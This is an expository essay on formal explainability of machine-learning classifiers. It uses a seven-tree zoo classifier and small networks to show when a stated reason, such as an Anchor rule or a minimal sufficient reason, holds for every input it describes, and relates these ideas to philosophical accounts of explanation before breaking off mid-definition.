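# When an explanation of a neural network's decision holds for every input it describes

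## An explanation that holds for one input and fails for another

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples. Its behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can simply read the reason for a decision off those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built tools that produce a reason for a single decision, for example that the network called a photograph a beagle because of certain patches of the image, or rated a loan as bad because the applicant's credit score was low.

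If an applicant's low score was the whole reason for their rating, then every applicant with a score that low should get the same rating. Someone can try to prove this or look for an applicant with a score that low and a different rating.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, gives a small example of an explanation that fails for some of the inputs it describes. Their program sorts animals into seven groups. They trained it on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), a table of 101 animals that records traits such as whether each one has hair, lays eggs or has a tail. The program classifies a pit viper as a reptile. To explain that answer, they ran Anchor, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Anchors* (2018). Anchor uses sampling to search for an if-then rule under which the answer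 stays the same with at least a chosen estimated probability. It returned this rule: if an animal has no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, the answer is "reptile".

Their entry for a toad also has no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. For the toad the program's answer is "amphibian".

### Checking both answers by hand

The program is a set of seven decision trees, one for each group, which Ignatiev and colleagues trained with the software XGBoost. Each tree makes a single yes-or-no test and contributes one score to its group. The group with the highest score is the answer. The merit of this program as an example is that the whole of it fits on a page:

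| Group | Test | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
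| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The pit viper's highest score is 0.0290, for reptile, and comes from "venomous". The toad's highest score is 0.0079, for amphibian, and comes from "no tail". The two animals have the same results on the other five tests.

Anchor's rule mentions neither venom nor tails. Two of its four conditions, hair and teeth, correspond to no test in the program at all, so they cannot have affected the answer. This is not peculiar to the pit viper: *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a later comparison on single decision trees, reports that Anchor's rules often include features that played no part in the decision. (The original data record the pit viper as having teeth, as the rows that Crowe (2022), in *Zoo Animal Classification*, reproduces make clear. The worked example has it without teeth.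 Since no tree tests for teeth, the scores are the same either way.)

### The terms, and a full count

A program like this is a *classifier*, a function that gives each input exactly one *label*, here one of the seven groups. An input is a list of values for a fixed set of *features*, such as "tail: yes" or "legs: 4". The *feature space* is the set of all combinations of feature values that the classifier accepts. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) defines it as the product of the ranges of the separate features, so it includes combinations that no animal has, such as feathers with fins and six legs.

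A *predicate* is a condition that each input either satisfies or does not. "No fins" is a predicate, and so is the condition in Anchor's rule, which joins four shorter ones with "and". A *counterexample* to the rule is an input, such as the toad, that satisfies the predicate but gets a different label.

The explanation fails for many other inputs too. Without the animals' names, the data have fifteen yes-or-no features and a number of legs that can take six values, which makes 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608 possible inputs. Anchor's predicate fixes four of the yes-or-no features, so 2¹¹ × 6 = 12,288 inputs satisfy it. The table determines the label of each one. Half of them, 6,144, have feathers and get "bird". Of those without feathers, 1,024 have six legs and get "bug", and another 2,560 have no backbone and get "invertebrate". A further 640 have a backbone but neither venom nor a tail, like the toad,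 and get "amphibian". Only the remaining 1,920, fewer than one in six of the inputs that satisfy the predicate, get "reptile".

Most of these combinations describe no animal that has existed, and people disagree about whether an explanation has to hold for them. But this rule fails even for real animals. In the rows that Crowe reproduces, a wren satisfies the rule because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and its feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853. A worm also satisfies the rule, and its lack of a backbone gives "invertebrate" a score of 0.1088.

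Ignatiev and colleagues computed a rule for the pit viper that has no counterexamples, using logical reasoning over the seven trees instead of sampling. The rule is that an animal with no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail is classified as a reptile. As the table shows, these six conditions settle every test except the one for venom, and they give the six groups other than reptile scores of −0.0537 or lower. The reptile score is 0.0290 for a venomous animal and −0.0445 for any other, so it is the highest in both cases. All 1,024 inputs that satisfy the conditions therefore get "reptile". The rule can leave out venom, even though venom gave the pit viper its winning score, because the pit viper would have been classified as a reptile without it.

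The data contain two entries for "frog" that differ only in whether the frog is venomous. According to the scores in the table, the classifier labels the non-venomous frog "amphibian" and the venomous one "reptile". The second label is wrong, but an explanation still has to account for the label the classifier gave, which here is due to the venom.

### The same question for a neural network

A neural network computes its scores differently. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. These units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer computes one score per label. The network chooses the label with the highest score, as the trees do, but nobody can write out its whole calculation in seven rows and see which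 inputs get which label.

The paper that introduced Anchor includes an explanation that holds for one input and fails for another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin applied the tool to a neural network that answers questions about pictures, using a photograph of a dog. The network answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and Anchor's explanation was the single word "What". The network also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?", so the explanation did point to a real flaw in the network. But the paper also lists the question "What color is the wall?", to which the network answered "white". That question contains "What" too, so it is a counterexample if we read the explanation as a claim about every question.

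Ribeiro and colleagues wrote only that the network would answer "dog" to many questions about this image. They had set Anchor to accept a rule once it kept the label in an estimated 95% of the variants that the tool generates, so the exception is consistent with what they wrote. A reader who sees only "because of the word 'What'" cannot tell that the rule allows exceptions.

Other common tools produce scores or shaded images rather than rules, so the reader has to infer the reason for the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, with the nearest copies counting most. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. The saliency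 maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) highlight the areas of an image that count towards a given label. Marques-Silva concludes that most explanation tools in use offer no guarantee of rigour.

Suppose someone explains a network's label for one input by pointing to a property of that input. Does every input with that property get the same label, and how could anyone know?

### Who needs the answer

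An explanation can be useful even if it holds for only one input. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software has diagnosed flu. The explanation shows that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor uses this to decide whether to believe the diagnosis of this one patient, and doesn't need to know what the software would do with the next. The same paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of a single message was enough to show that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The explanation would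 have been just as useful if the word had not decided the classification of some other message.

People readily apply an explanation of one case to a new case, but it may not hold there. Ribeiro and colleagues gave this as a reason for building Anchor. They had trained a neural network to judge whether a film review was favourable, and LIME's explanation for the sentence "This movie is not bad" gave the word "not" a positive influence. Someone who assumed that "not" would also have a positive influence in a sentence containing "not good" would have been wrong about the network. Anchor instead gave a rule that "not" with "bad" leads to a favourable verdict, and another that "not" with "good" leads to an unfavourable one. These rules make clear which sentences they are meant to cover, but they can still have exceptions among those sentences. Ignatiev and colleagues checked Anchor's rules on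 five larger data sets and, on four of them, found exceptions to most of the rules.

One rule that Anchor produced for a model of loan defaults is that a FICO score (the standard American credit score) of 649 or less means "bad loan". A loan officer who sees this rule given as the reason for one applicant's rating will expect the same rating for the next applicant with a score of 640, and may tell that applicant so. If the rule has exceptions, the officer has given a reason that the model does not always follow.

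The difference between "nearly always" and "always" can change an auditor's conclusion. Anchor also produced rules for a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again. One rule predicts "not rearrested" for a person with no prior offences, no prison violations and a non-property crime. The rule does not mention race. If it holds for every input it describes, race cannot change the label of anyone who fits the description. If it holds for only 95% of the people it describes, the other 5% could all be of one race, and the rule would look the same. Another rule for this model includes "black" among its conditions, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

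A rule with unknown exceptions is even less useful to a safety engineer. Suppose a vision network in a car labels a scene "obstacle", and the explanation is a shape in the middle of the lane. The engineer wants to know whether the network would label any other scene with that shape in the same place "clear road". Finding no such failure in thousands of sampled scenes is some evidence that there are none, but the network could still fail on a scene that wasn't sampled.

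## The claim in logical form

The loan officer, the auditor and the safety engineer all want to know whether a stated reason has exceptions. To prove or refute that, they first have to write the claim out exactly. Let f be the classifier, v the input whose label needs explaining, y the label, P the predicate that someone gives as the reason, and D a set of inputs that includes v. The claim has three conditions:

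1. P(v) is true.
2. f(v) = y.
3. For every x in D, if P(x) is true, then f(x) = y. In symbols: ∀x ∈ D, P(x) → f(x) = y.

A predicate that meets all three is a *sufficient reason* for the label.

P(v) must be true because a rule can explain an input's label only if the input satisfies the rule. Ignatiev and colleagues computed a rule for the pit viper, and their classifier labels every animal that satisfies it "reptile". The classifier also labels the venomous frog "reptile", but the rule requires a tail and no legs. The frog has four legs and no tail, so the rule cannot be the reason for its label.

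The condition f(v) = y follows from the other two, because v is in D, but stating it makes clear which label needs explaining.

The condition about every x in D is the hard one to establish. It applies only to inputs that satisfy P. Inputs that fail P may get a different label, or the same label for another reason. Whether the condition holds also depends on which inputs D contains. In the pit viper example, D is the whole feature space.

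This condition is false exactly when some x in D satisfies P and has f(x) ≠ y, so one counterexample refutes the claim. The toad alone refutes Anchor's rule for the pit viper. The other 10,367 counterexamples show how badly the rule fails.

The 1,920 inputs that satisfy Anchor's rule and get "reptile" do not prove the rule. A proof has to cover every input that satisfies P, either by checking each one or by a general argument that covers them all. When a feature is a continuous number, such as a person's height, infinitely many inputs may satisfy P, and then only a general argument can prove the rule.

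### Two predicates that are always sufficient

A reason can have no exceptions and still be useless. Let P be "x equals v". Only the pit viper's list of traits satisfies this predicate, and that list gets the pit viper's label, so there can be no counterexample. Or let P be "f(x) = y", which here means "the classifier labels x a reptile". According to the table of scores, 7,680 inputs satisfy this predicate, and all of them get "reptile" by definition. Both predicates would have no exceptions for any classifier, so neither provides information about this one.

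A useful reason has to hold for more inputs than v alone, and it has to describe those inputs in terms other than their label. Suppose P may mention only an animal's traits. This rules out "the classifier labels x a reptile", so someone has to work out which traits lead to that label. This is possible with seven small trees, which label an animal a reptile exactly when it has a backbone, has no feathers, milk or fins, does not have six legs, and has a tail or is venomous. This condition fully describes how the classifier picks out reptiles. The same 7,680 inputs satisfy both conditions, so the first was trivial because of its wording. For a large network, though, a condition written in terms of traits could be as long as the network's own calculation, so restricting the vocabulary is not much use without some limit on length.

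A useful reason should also contain nothing unnecessary. The pit viper lays eggs, and adding "lays eggs" to a correct rule leaves it correct, but a reader would wrongly think that laying eggs matters. A sufficient reason made of feature values of v is *minimal* if dropping any one of those values makes a counterexample possible.

Minimality usually makes a reason cover more inputs, since each value dropped lets more inputs satisfy P, but it does not guarantee this. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a classifier with three yes-or-no features, X, Y and Z, whose answer is positive when Z is true and X and Y are both true or both false. For an input with all three true, changing any one of them makes the answer negative, so the only minimal sufficient reason is the complete list of values, which is "x equals v" again. The predicate "Z is true and X equals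 Y" covers two inputs and describes the classifier better, but it is not a list of feature values.

### Fixed values, ranges and formulas

How much a reason can cover therefore depends on the language in which people write P. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, compare several languages on a neural network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a number from 0 to 4, and two ReLU units:

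- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The score for label c₁ is h₁ − 4h₂, and the score for label c₂ is the same number with the opposite sign. A tie goes to c₁. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the label is c₁. Here are three sufficient reasons for that label, followed by the network's exact condition for c₁:

| Form of P | Predicate | Share of the feature space |
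|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Ranges | 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4 | 19% |
| Formula | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
| Exact condition for c₁ | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The first three are correct because x₁ + x₃ is at least 4 in each case and x₂ is never more than 4, so h₂ is 0 and the label is c₁. The last row comes from the scores, which give label c₁ when h₁ ≥ 4h₂. If h₂ is positive, this means 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which rearranges to the inequality in the table. If h₂ is 0, then x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ and the inequality still holds.

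The simplest language uses fixed values. P is a list of conditions of the form "feature i has the value it has in v", so naming a set of features is enough to state the reason. This works well for yes-or-no traits but badly for measurements, because almost no other input has exactly the same value. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* that a reason mentioning a patient's height of 1.825 m is less informative than one mentioning a height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m.

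Their remedy is to start from a minimal sufficient reason and widen each value to a set of values, as far as possible without admitting a counterexample. Their example is a program that calculates course grades. A student's score is the larger of the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of the marks for a quiz (30%), an exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project has a score of 8. The quiz mark of 5 and the project mark of 8 are a minimal sufficient reason for the B. The project keeps the score at 8 or more, and with 5 for the quiz, even full marks in the exam and homework give an average of only 8.5. After widening, the reason is a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. The wider range shows that the quiz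 mark mattered only because it was not high.

Widening also works for features that are not numbers. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a patient whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease because the patient is at least 55 and has blood type A. Blood type B would have led to the same judgment, so "type A or B" is the more informative condition. We can widen the pit viper's rule in the same way. The classifier's only test of leg count is whether it is six, so "no legs" can become "any number of legs except six". The rule then covers 5,120 inputs instead of 1,024 and still has no counterexamples.

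How much of the space a reason covers depends on which feature is widened first. In the small network, start from x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. If x₁ is widened first, its lower limit can drop to 1/6, but x₃ must then stay at 3 or more, and the reason covers 24% of the space. If x₃ is widened first, its lower limit can drop to 2 while x₁ stays at 1 or more, and the reason covers 38%. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) tried to reduce this effect by limiting how far the first features could widen. On 12 data sets, their reasons covered up to 72.6% more inputs than when each feature was widened as far as possible, and took about 56% longer to compute.

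Separate ranges still cannot express a relation between features. For example, no pair of ranges can express the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which allows a low x₁ only if x₃ is high enough. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts no restriction on the shape of P. It calls a formula a *space explanation* of a label if every input in the feature space that satisfies the formula gets that label. Fixed values and ranges are special cases. In a network that predicts heart attack risk, the paper's method found an explanation that relates a patient's age to their cholesterol level.

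### How Craig interpolation produces a formula

Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas with Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic. It starts from two statements that cannot both be true:

- A: x equals v.
- B: x is in the feature space, and the network gives x a label other than y.

Statement A refers only to the features. Statement B describes the network's whole calculation, so it also refers to the values of the units inside the network. A and B contradict each other because the network gives v the label y.

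A *Craig interpolant* of A and B is a formula I such that A implies I, I and B cannot both be true, and I mentions only what A and B both mention, which here means the features. A reason needs all three properties. Because A implies I, I is true of v. Because I contradicts B, no input that satisfies I gets another label. And because I mentions only features, it does not refer to the network's internals.

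A program gets I from the proof that A and B contradict each other. In effect, it keeps the part of "x equals v" that the proof used. But there are many interpolants, including the two trivial predicates "x equals v" and the exact condition for y, if the latter is written in terms of features. So the method guarantees that I is correct, but not that it is useful.

Experiments by Labbaf and colleagues, who tried five interpolation algorithms on three networks, support this. The most cautious algorithm returned "x equals v" every time. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels, the most permissive algorithm returned formulas averaging about 67,000 inequalities. The other three averaged 209, which is still a lot to read.

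Results were better on the heart-attack network, which has 13 features. A minimal sufficient reason fixed about eight of them on average. Each of the three middle interpolation algorithms fixed at most 3% of the features to a single value on average, but their formulas averaged 51 inequalities. For one of these algorithms, removing every redundant inequality brought the average below four, but took about 17 seconds per input instead of 0.04. On the two larger networks, the same reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit. These results support Kolárik and colleagues' description of a conflict between generality and readability.

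### Minimal reasons and their names

Researchers have given minimal sufficient reasons several names. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called them prime implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. In logic, a prime implicant is a list of conditions that guarantees a result and includes no unnecessary ones. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed them for neural networks and called them *abductive explanations*, which later papers shorten to AXp. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to something that would entail it.

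Darwiche and Hirth introduced the term "sufficient reason" for the same thing, and they define it as minimal. Others use the term more loosely. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), for example, distinguishes sufficient reasons from minimal ones. The looser usage is convenient when P can be any formula. Under this usage, a sufficient reason is any predicate that meets the three conditions, and "minimal sufficient reason", "AXp" and "PI-explanation" all mean a sufficient reason made of feature values, none of which can be removed without losing sufficiency.

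Minimal does not mean smallest. Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam, and good grades. It admits a student for whom all four are "yes", and this decision has three minimal sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first-time applicant and passed the exam
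- first-time applicant, passed the exam and good grades

Dropping any condition from any of the three reasons makes that reason cover an applicant whom the classifier rejects. Work experience and the exam, for example, are not enough for someone who has applied before and has poor grades. So all three reasons are *subset-minimal*, which is what "minimal" means in the definition of an AXp. Only the reason with two conditions is also the smallest, and it covers four of the sixteen possible applicants, while each of the others covers two.

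A decision can have many minimal reasons. Shih and colleagues also examined a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican who had voted on all 16 issues, they found 30 minimal sufficient reasons. The two shortest consisted of nine votes each, so a decision can have more than one smallest reason.

A subset-minimal reason can be much longer than the smallest one. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two kinds for the tree-based models in their work on checking Anchor. On a German credit data set with 21 features, subset-minimal reasons had nine features on average and the smallest ones had 6.3. On a data set of loans, both averaged 1.4. Finding the smallest reason is harder, so most tools look only for a subset-minimal one.

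### What would have changed the label

Someone refused a loan may want to know what would have avoided the refusal more than what guaranteed it. A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, is a minimal set of features such that some change to their values, with all other features fixed, changes the label. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call this a necessary reason.

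The pit viper has six contrastive explanations. To keep the example simple, treat "six legs" as a yes-or-no feature, as the classifier does. The scores in the table of seven trees then give these results:

| Change to the pit viper | New highest score | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Add feathers | 0.2853 | Bird |
| Add milk | 0.3615 | Mammal |
| Remove the backbone | 0.1088 | Invertebrate |
| Add fins | 0.1946 | Fish |
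| Give it six legs | 0.1842 | Bug |
| Remove both tail and venom | 0.0079 | Amphibian |

Removing only the tail leaves the reptile score at 0.0290, above the amphibian score of 0.0079. Removing only the venom lowers the reptile score to −0.0445, which is still above the amphibian score of −0.0547. So the last change, from reptile to amphibian, requires removing both features.

The pit viper has two minimal sufficient reasons. They share five conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, and not six legs. One also requires a tail, and the other requires venom.

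These two lists determine each other. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this for every input of every classifier, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Their theorem is that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

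The pit viper illustrates this. Feathers, milk, backbone, fins and six legs are each a contrastive explanation by themselves, and tail and venom together are the sixth. A hitting set, which shares a member with each of these six, must therefore contain all five single features and at least one of tail and venom. The minimal hitting sets are the five features with tail and the five with venom, which are the two minimal sufficient reasons. The same method recovers the contrastive explanations from those two reasons. Each of the five shared features belongs to both reasons, so it is a minimal hitting set by itself. The only other minimal hitting set combines tail from one reason with venom from the other. These six sets are the contrastive explanations.

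Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in some contrastive explanation could change the label while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, which is impossible because fixing a sufficient reason guarantees the label. Conversely, if a set of features shares a member with every contrastive explanation, fixing that set guarantees the label. If it did not, some change to the remaining features would alter the label, so those features would include a contrastive explanation that has no feature in common with the set.

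A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Hair and teeth, which Anchor included in its rule for the pit viper, belong to no explanation of either kind.

A contrastive explanation guarantees less than a sufficient reason does. It guarantees only that some change to the named features alters the label. In the leg-counting example, "legs" is a contrastive explanation for the pit viper because giving it six legs changes the label, even though giving it any other number, such as four, does not.

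Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind of counterfactual explanation that also states the new values and which other features must stay fixed, so a rejected applicant could act on it. One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, and the answer is "yes" if the third is true or if the first two are both true. When only the first is true, the answer is "no". Making the third true guarantees a "yes" whatever happens to the others, while making the second true guarantees it only as long as the first stays true.

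### When there are several reasons

If a decision has several minimal sufficient reasons, reporting only one of them is accurate but incomplete. Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as all its minimal sufficient reasons joined by "or". In their version of the admissions example, a classifier admits anyone who passed the exam and also has good grades, has work experience or has applied before. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are poor. The complete reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and either has work experience or has applied before. The classifier also admits Susan, who passed the exam and has good grades, but she does not satisfy Greg's complete reason because she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Two inputs can therefore get the same label without sharing a sufficient reason,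 although sharing one guarantees the same label.

Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single minimal sufficient reason. They would say that the classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has good grades, but they would not say that it admitted Greg because of any particular set of his characteristics. The same standard rules out "because" for the pit viper, since either the tail or the venom would have been enough when combined with the other five conditions.

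## Whether "because of P" implies "whenever P"

Darwiche and Hirth's standard for "because" is much stricter than ordinary speech. A loan officer who says "you got a bad rating because of your credit score" has not checked whether the rating has a single minimal sufficient reason, and may not even mean that the score was enough by itself. Does the officer's statement imply that everyone with that score gets a bad rating? The argument that it does has three premises:

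1. "The network gave v the label y because of P" states the whole reason for the label.
2. The network is a deterministic function of its input, so the same input always gets the same label.
3. The whole reason for a deterministic function's output gives the same output wherever it recurs.

It follows that every input with property P gets the label y.

Determinism is the easiest premise to accept. The weights stay the same after training, and a classifier by definition gives each input exactly one label. If a program draws random numbers while it runs, the argument still works as long as we count those numbers as part of the input.

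If P is the whole reason for the label of v, every input with P must get the same label. Suppose another input x has P but gets a different label. A function gives identical inputs the same label, so x must differ from v in some way that affects the label, and that difference lies outside P because both inputs have P. The label of v therefore depended on something that P leaves out, so P was not the whole reason. For example, the pit viper and the toad both have a backbone and lack feathers, milk, fins and six legs, but the toad gets a different label because it has neither a tail nor venom. The whole reason for the pit viper's label must include at least one of those two traits.

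The premise about recurrence is thus close to a definition of "whole reason". The argument is valid, but it applies to an explanation only if the speaker has stated the whole reason.

### Explanation as deduction from a law

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar inference since Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, that explaining an event means deducing it from a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required a description of the event to follow logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, called these laws "covering laws".

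A sufficient reason fits this pattern:

- Law: every input in D that satisfies P gets the label y.
- Particular fact: v is in D and satisfies P.
- Conclusion: v gets the label y.

Hempel thought that an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. He also accepted explanations whose law makes the event highly probable rather than certain, such as explaining a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection by treatment with penicillin. Anchor's rules resemble these probabilistic explanations, since the label stays the same in an estimated 95% of variants.

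Hempel distinguished laws, which can explain their instances, from generalizations that merely happen to be true. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure explains why a particular sample expanded. But even if all members of the Greensbury School Board of 1964 were bald, their membership would not explain their baldness. A rule that happens to have no exceptions among 101 animals in a table may be like the school board generalization, whereas a rule proved for the whole feature space is more like the law about gases, because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

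The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people explain things without mentioning any law. Saying that an inkwell spilled because someone's knee bumped the desk and caused it to spill seems a perfectly good explanation. Hempel replied that the word "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects the two events. In effect, Hempel was inferring a "whenever" from a "because", though the law can hardly be that bumping a desk always spills an inkwell.

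Donald Davidson argued in 1967 that a true causal statement need not use the terms of the law behind it. *Anomalous Monism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought a strict law must cover every cause and effect, but that this does not settle which vocabulary the law uses. For example, the animal classifier labels the venomous frog "reptile", and someone could truthfully say that the frog got this label because of the trait its keeper fears most. That trait is venom, and the law behind the label mentions venom, but there is no law that animals with a trait their keepers fear get the label "reptile".

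Philosophers disagree about whether causation requires strict laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, John McDowell thought that Davidson could do without this requirement. We don't have to settle this for a classifier, because the function f is a strict law that determines the label of every input. We only have to ask whether f gives y for every input that satisfies P.

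### Reasons that leave something out

Everyday reasons are usually partial. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They do not mean that a short circuit always sets a house on fire or that only a short circuit could have started this one. The fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place, and an overturned oil stove could have started it instead. Mackie calls the short circuit an *INUS condition*, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result if, for some X and Y, the result occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is sufficient by itself.

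"Has a tail" is an INUS condition of the label "reptile":

- A: a tail
- X: a backbone, no feathers, no milk, no fins, and not six legs
- Y: venom, together with everything in X

The classifier gives the label "reptile" exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true. A tail is not sufficient for this label, since only 5,120 of the 98,304 possible inputs with a tail (about 5%) get it. X is not sufficient either, since the toad satisfies X and gets "amphibian".

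For the statement "A caused the result", Mackie also requires that A and X were both present and that no sufficient condition without A was present. The pit viper's tail does not meet the last requirement, because the animal is also venomous and so satisfies Y. Mackie discusses a similar case in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette in the same place. We would ordinarily hesitate to say that either one caused the fire.

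The pit viper's backbone passes all the tests because it is part of both sufficient conditions. On Mackie's account, "the classifier labelled it a reptile because it has a backbone" is therefore true. But "whenever an animal has a backbone, the classifier labels it a reptile" is false, since no animal with fins gets that label. So "because of P" can be true even when P is not the whole reason.

People can also make such statements without knowing what X and Y are. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is.

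A partial reason defended in this way does not let anyone predict the next case. If the loan officer means only that the score was one necessary part of some sufficient condition, the rating of the next applicant with the same score depends on conditions that the officer has not stated. Knowing that some such X exists doesn't help, because X could be "every other feature has the value it has in v", and then A and X together hold only when x equals v.

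The officer can make the reason predictive by stating the background conditions. Mackie calls the background of a causal question its *causal field*. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not before?", and exposure to radiation can be the answer. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to radiation did not?", and then radiation cannot be the answer because all of them were exposed.

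The causal field plays the same role as the domain D. Suppose D contains only the 10,240 inputs that satisfy X. Half of them have a tail, and the network labels all of those "reptile", so "has a tail" is a sufficient reason by itself within this D. If a speaker states both P and D, others can check the claim.

### Conditions that guarantee a label without explaining it

"Whenever P" does not imply "because of P" either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The deduction is sound and the generalization has no exceptions, but the pills have nothing to do with the result. According to Salmon, irrelevant information ruins an explanation even though it does no harm to an argument.

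In this example, a minimal sufficient reason leaves out the pills, because being male is enough to guarantee the result. Salmon's own remedy was similar. He counted a property as relevant only if it changes the probability of the outcome, and taking the pills leaves a man's probability of pregnancy at zero.

When D is the whole feature space, a minimal sufficient reason contains only features that the classifier uses. Let S be a minimal sufficient reason for v's label, and let i be a feature in S. Because S is minimal, some input x matches v on the rest of S but gets a different label. Changing feature i in x to its value in v produces an input that matches v on all of S and therefore gets v's label. Changing i alone has changed the label, so the classifier uses i.

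This proof assumes that the new input is also in D, which may not be true if D leaves out some combinations of features. Suppose that a lender's classifier uses only income, and that D contains only past applicants, all of whom had a high income if they had a platinum card. "Has a platinum card" may then be a minimal sufficient reason for "good loan", although the classifier doesn't use card information. A well-known objection to Hempel's account has the same form. Anyone can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. With a restricted D, even a vote against the winning side can be "sufficient" for the result of a majority vote.

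Minimality also depends on which features describe the input. In another standard example, salt dissolves in water after a witch has touched it with her wand. If "hexed" and "salt" are separate features, a minimal reason leaves out "hexed". But if a single feature has the values "hexed salt", "plain salt" and "sand", the minimal reason is "hexed salt", which includes the irrelevant hex. Widening the value to "hexed or plain salt", as Izza and colleagues do with numbers, removes the hex.

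### Causal definitions

Another way to exclude irrelevant conditions is to require that an explanation mention a cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) does this with Halpern's general definitions of causation. A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that determine their values. A *context* fixes everything that comes from outside the model. For an image classifier, the variables are the pixels and the output, and each context corresponds to one image. Researchers can then ask what the output would be if they set some pixels to other values.

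Certain values of a set of variables are an *actual cause* of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- The variables have those values, and the outcome occurs.
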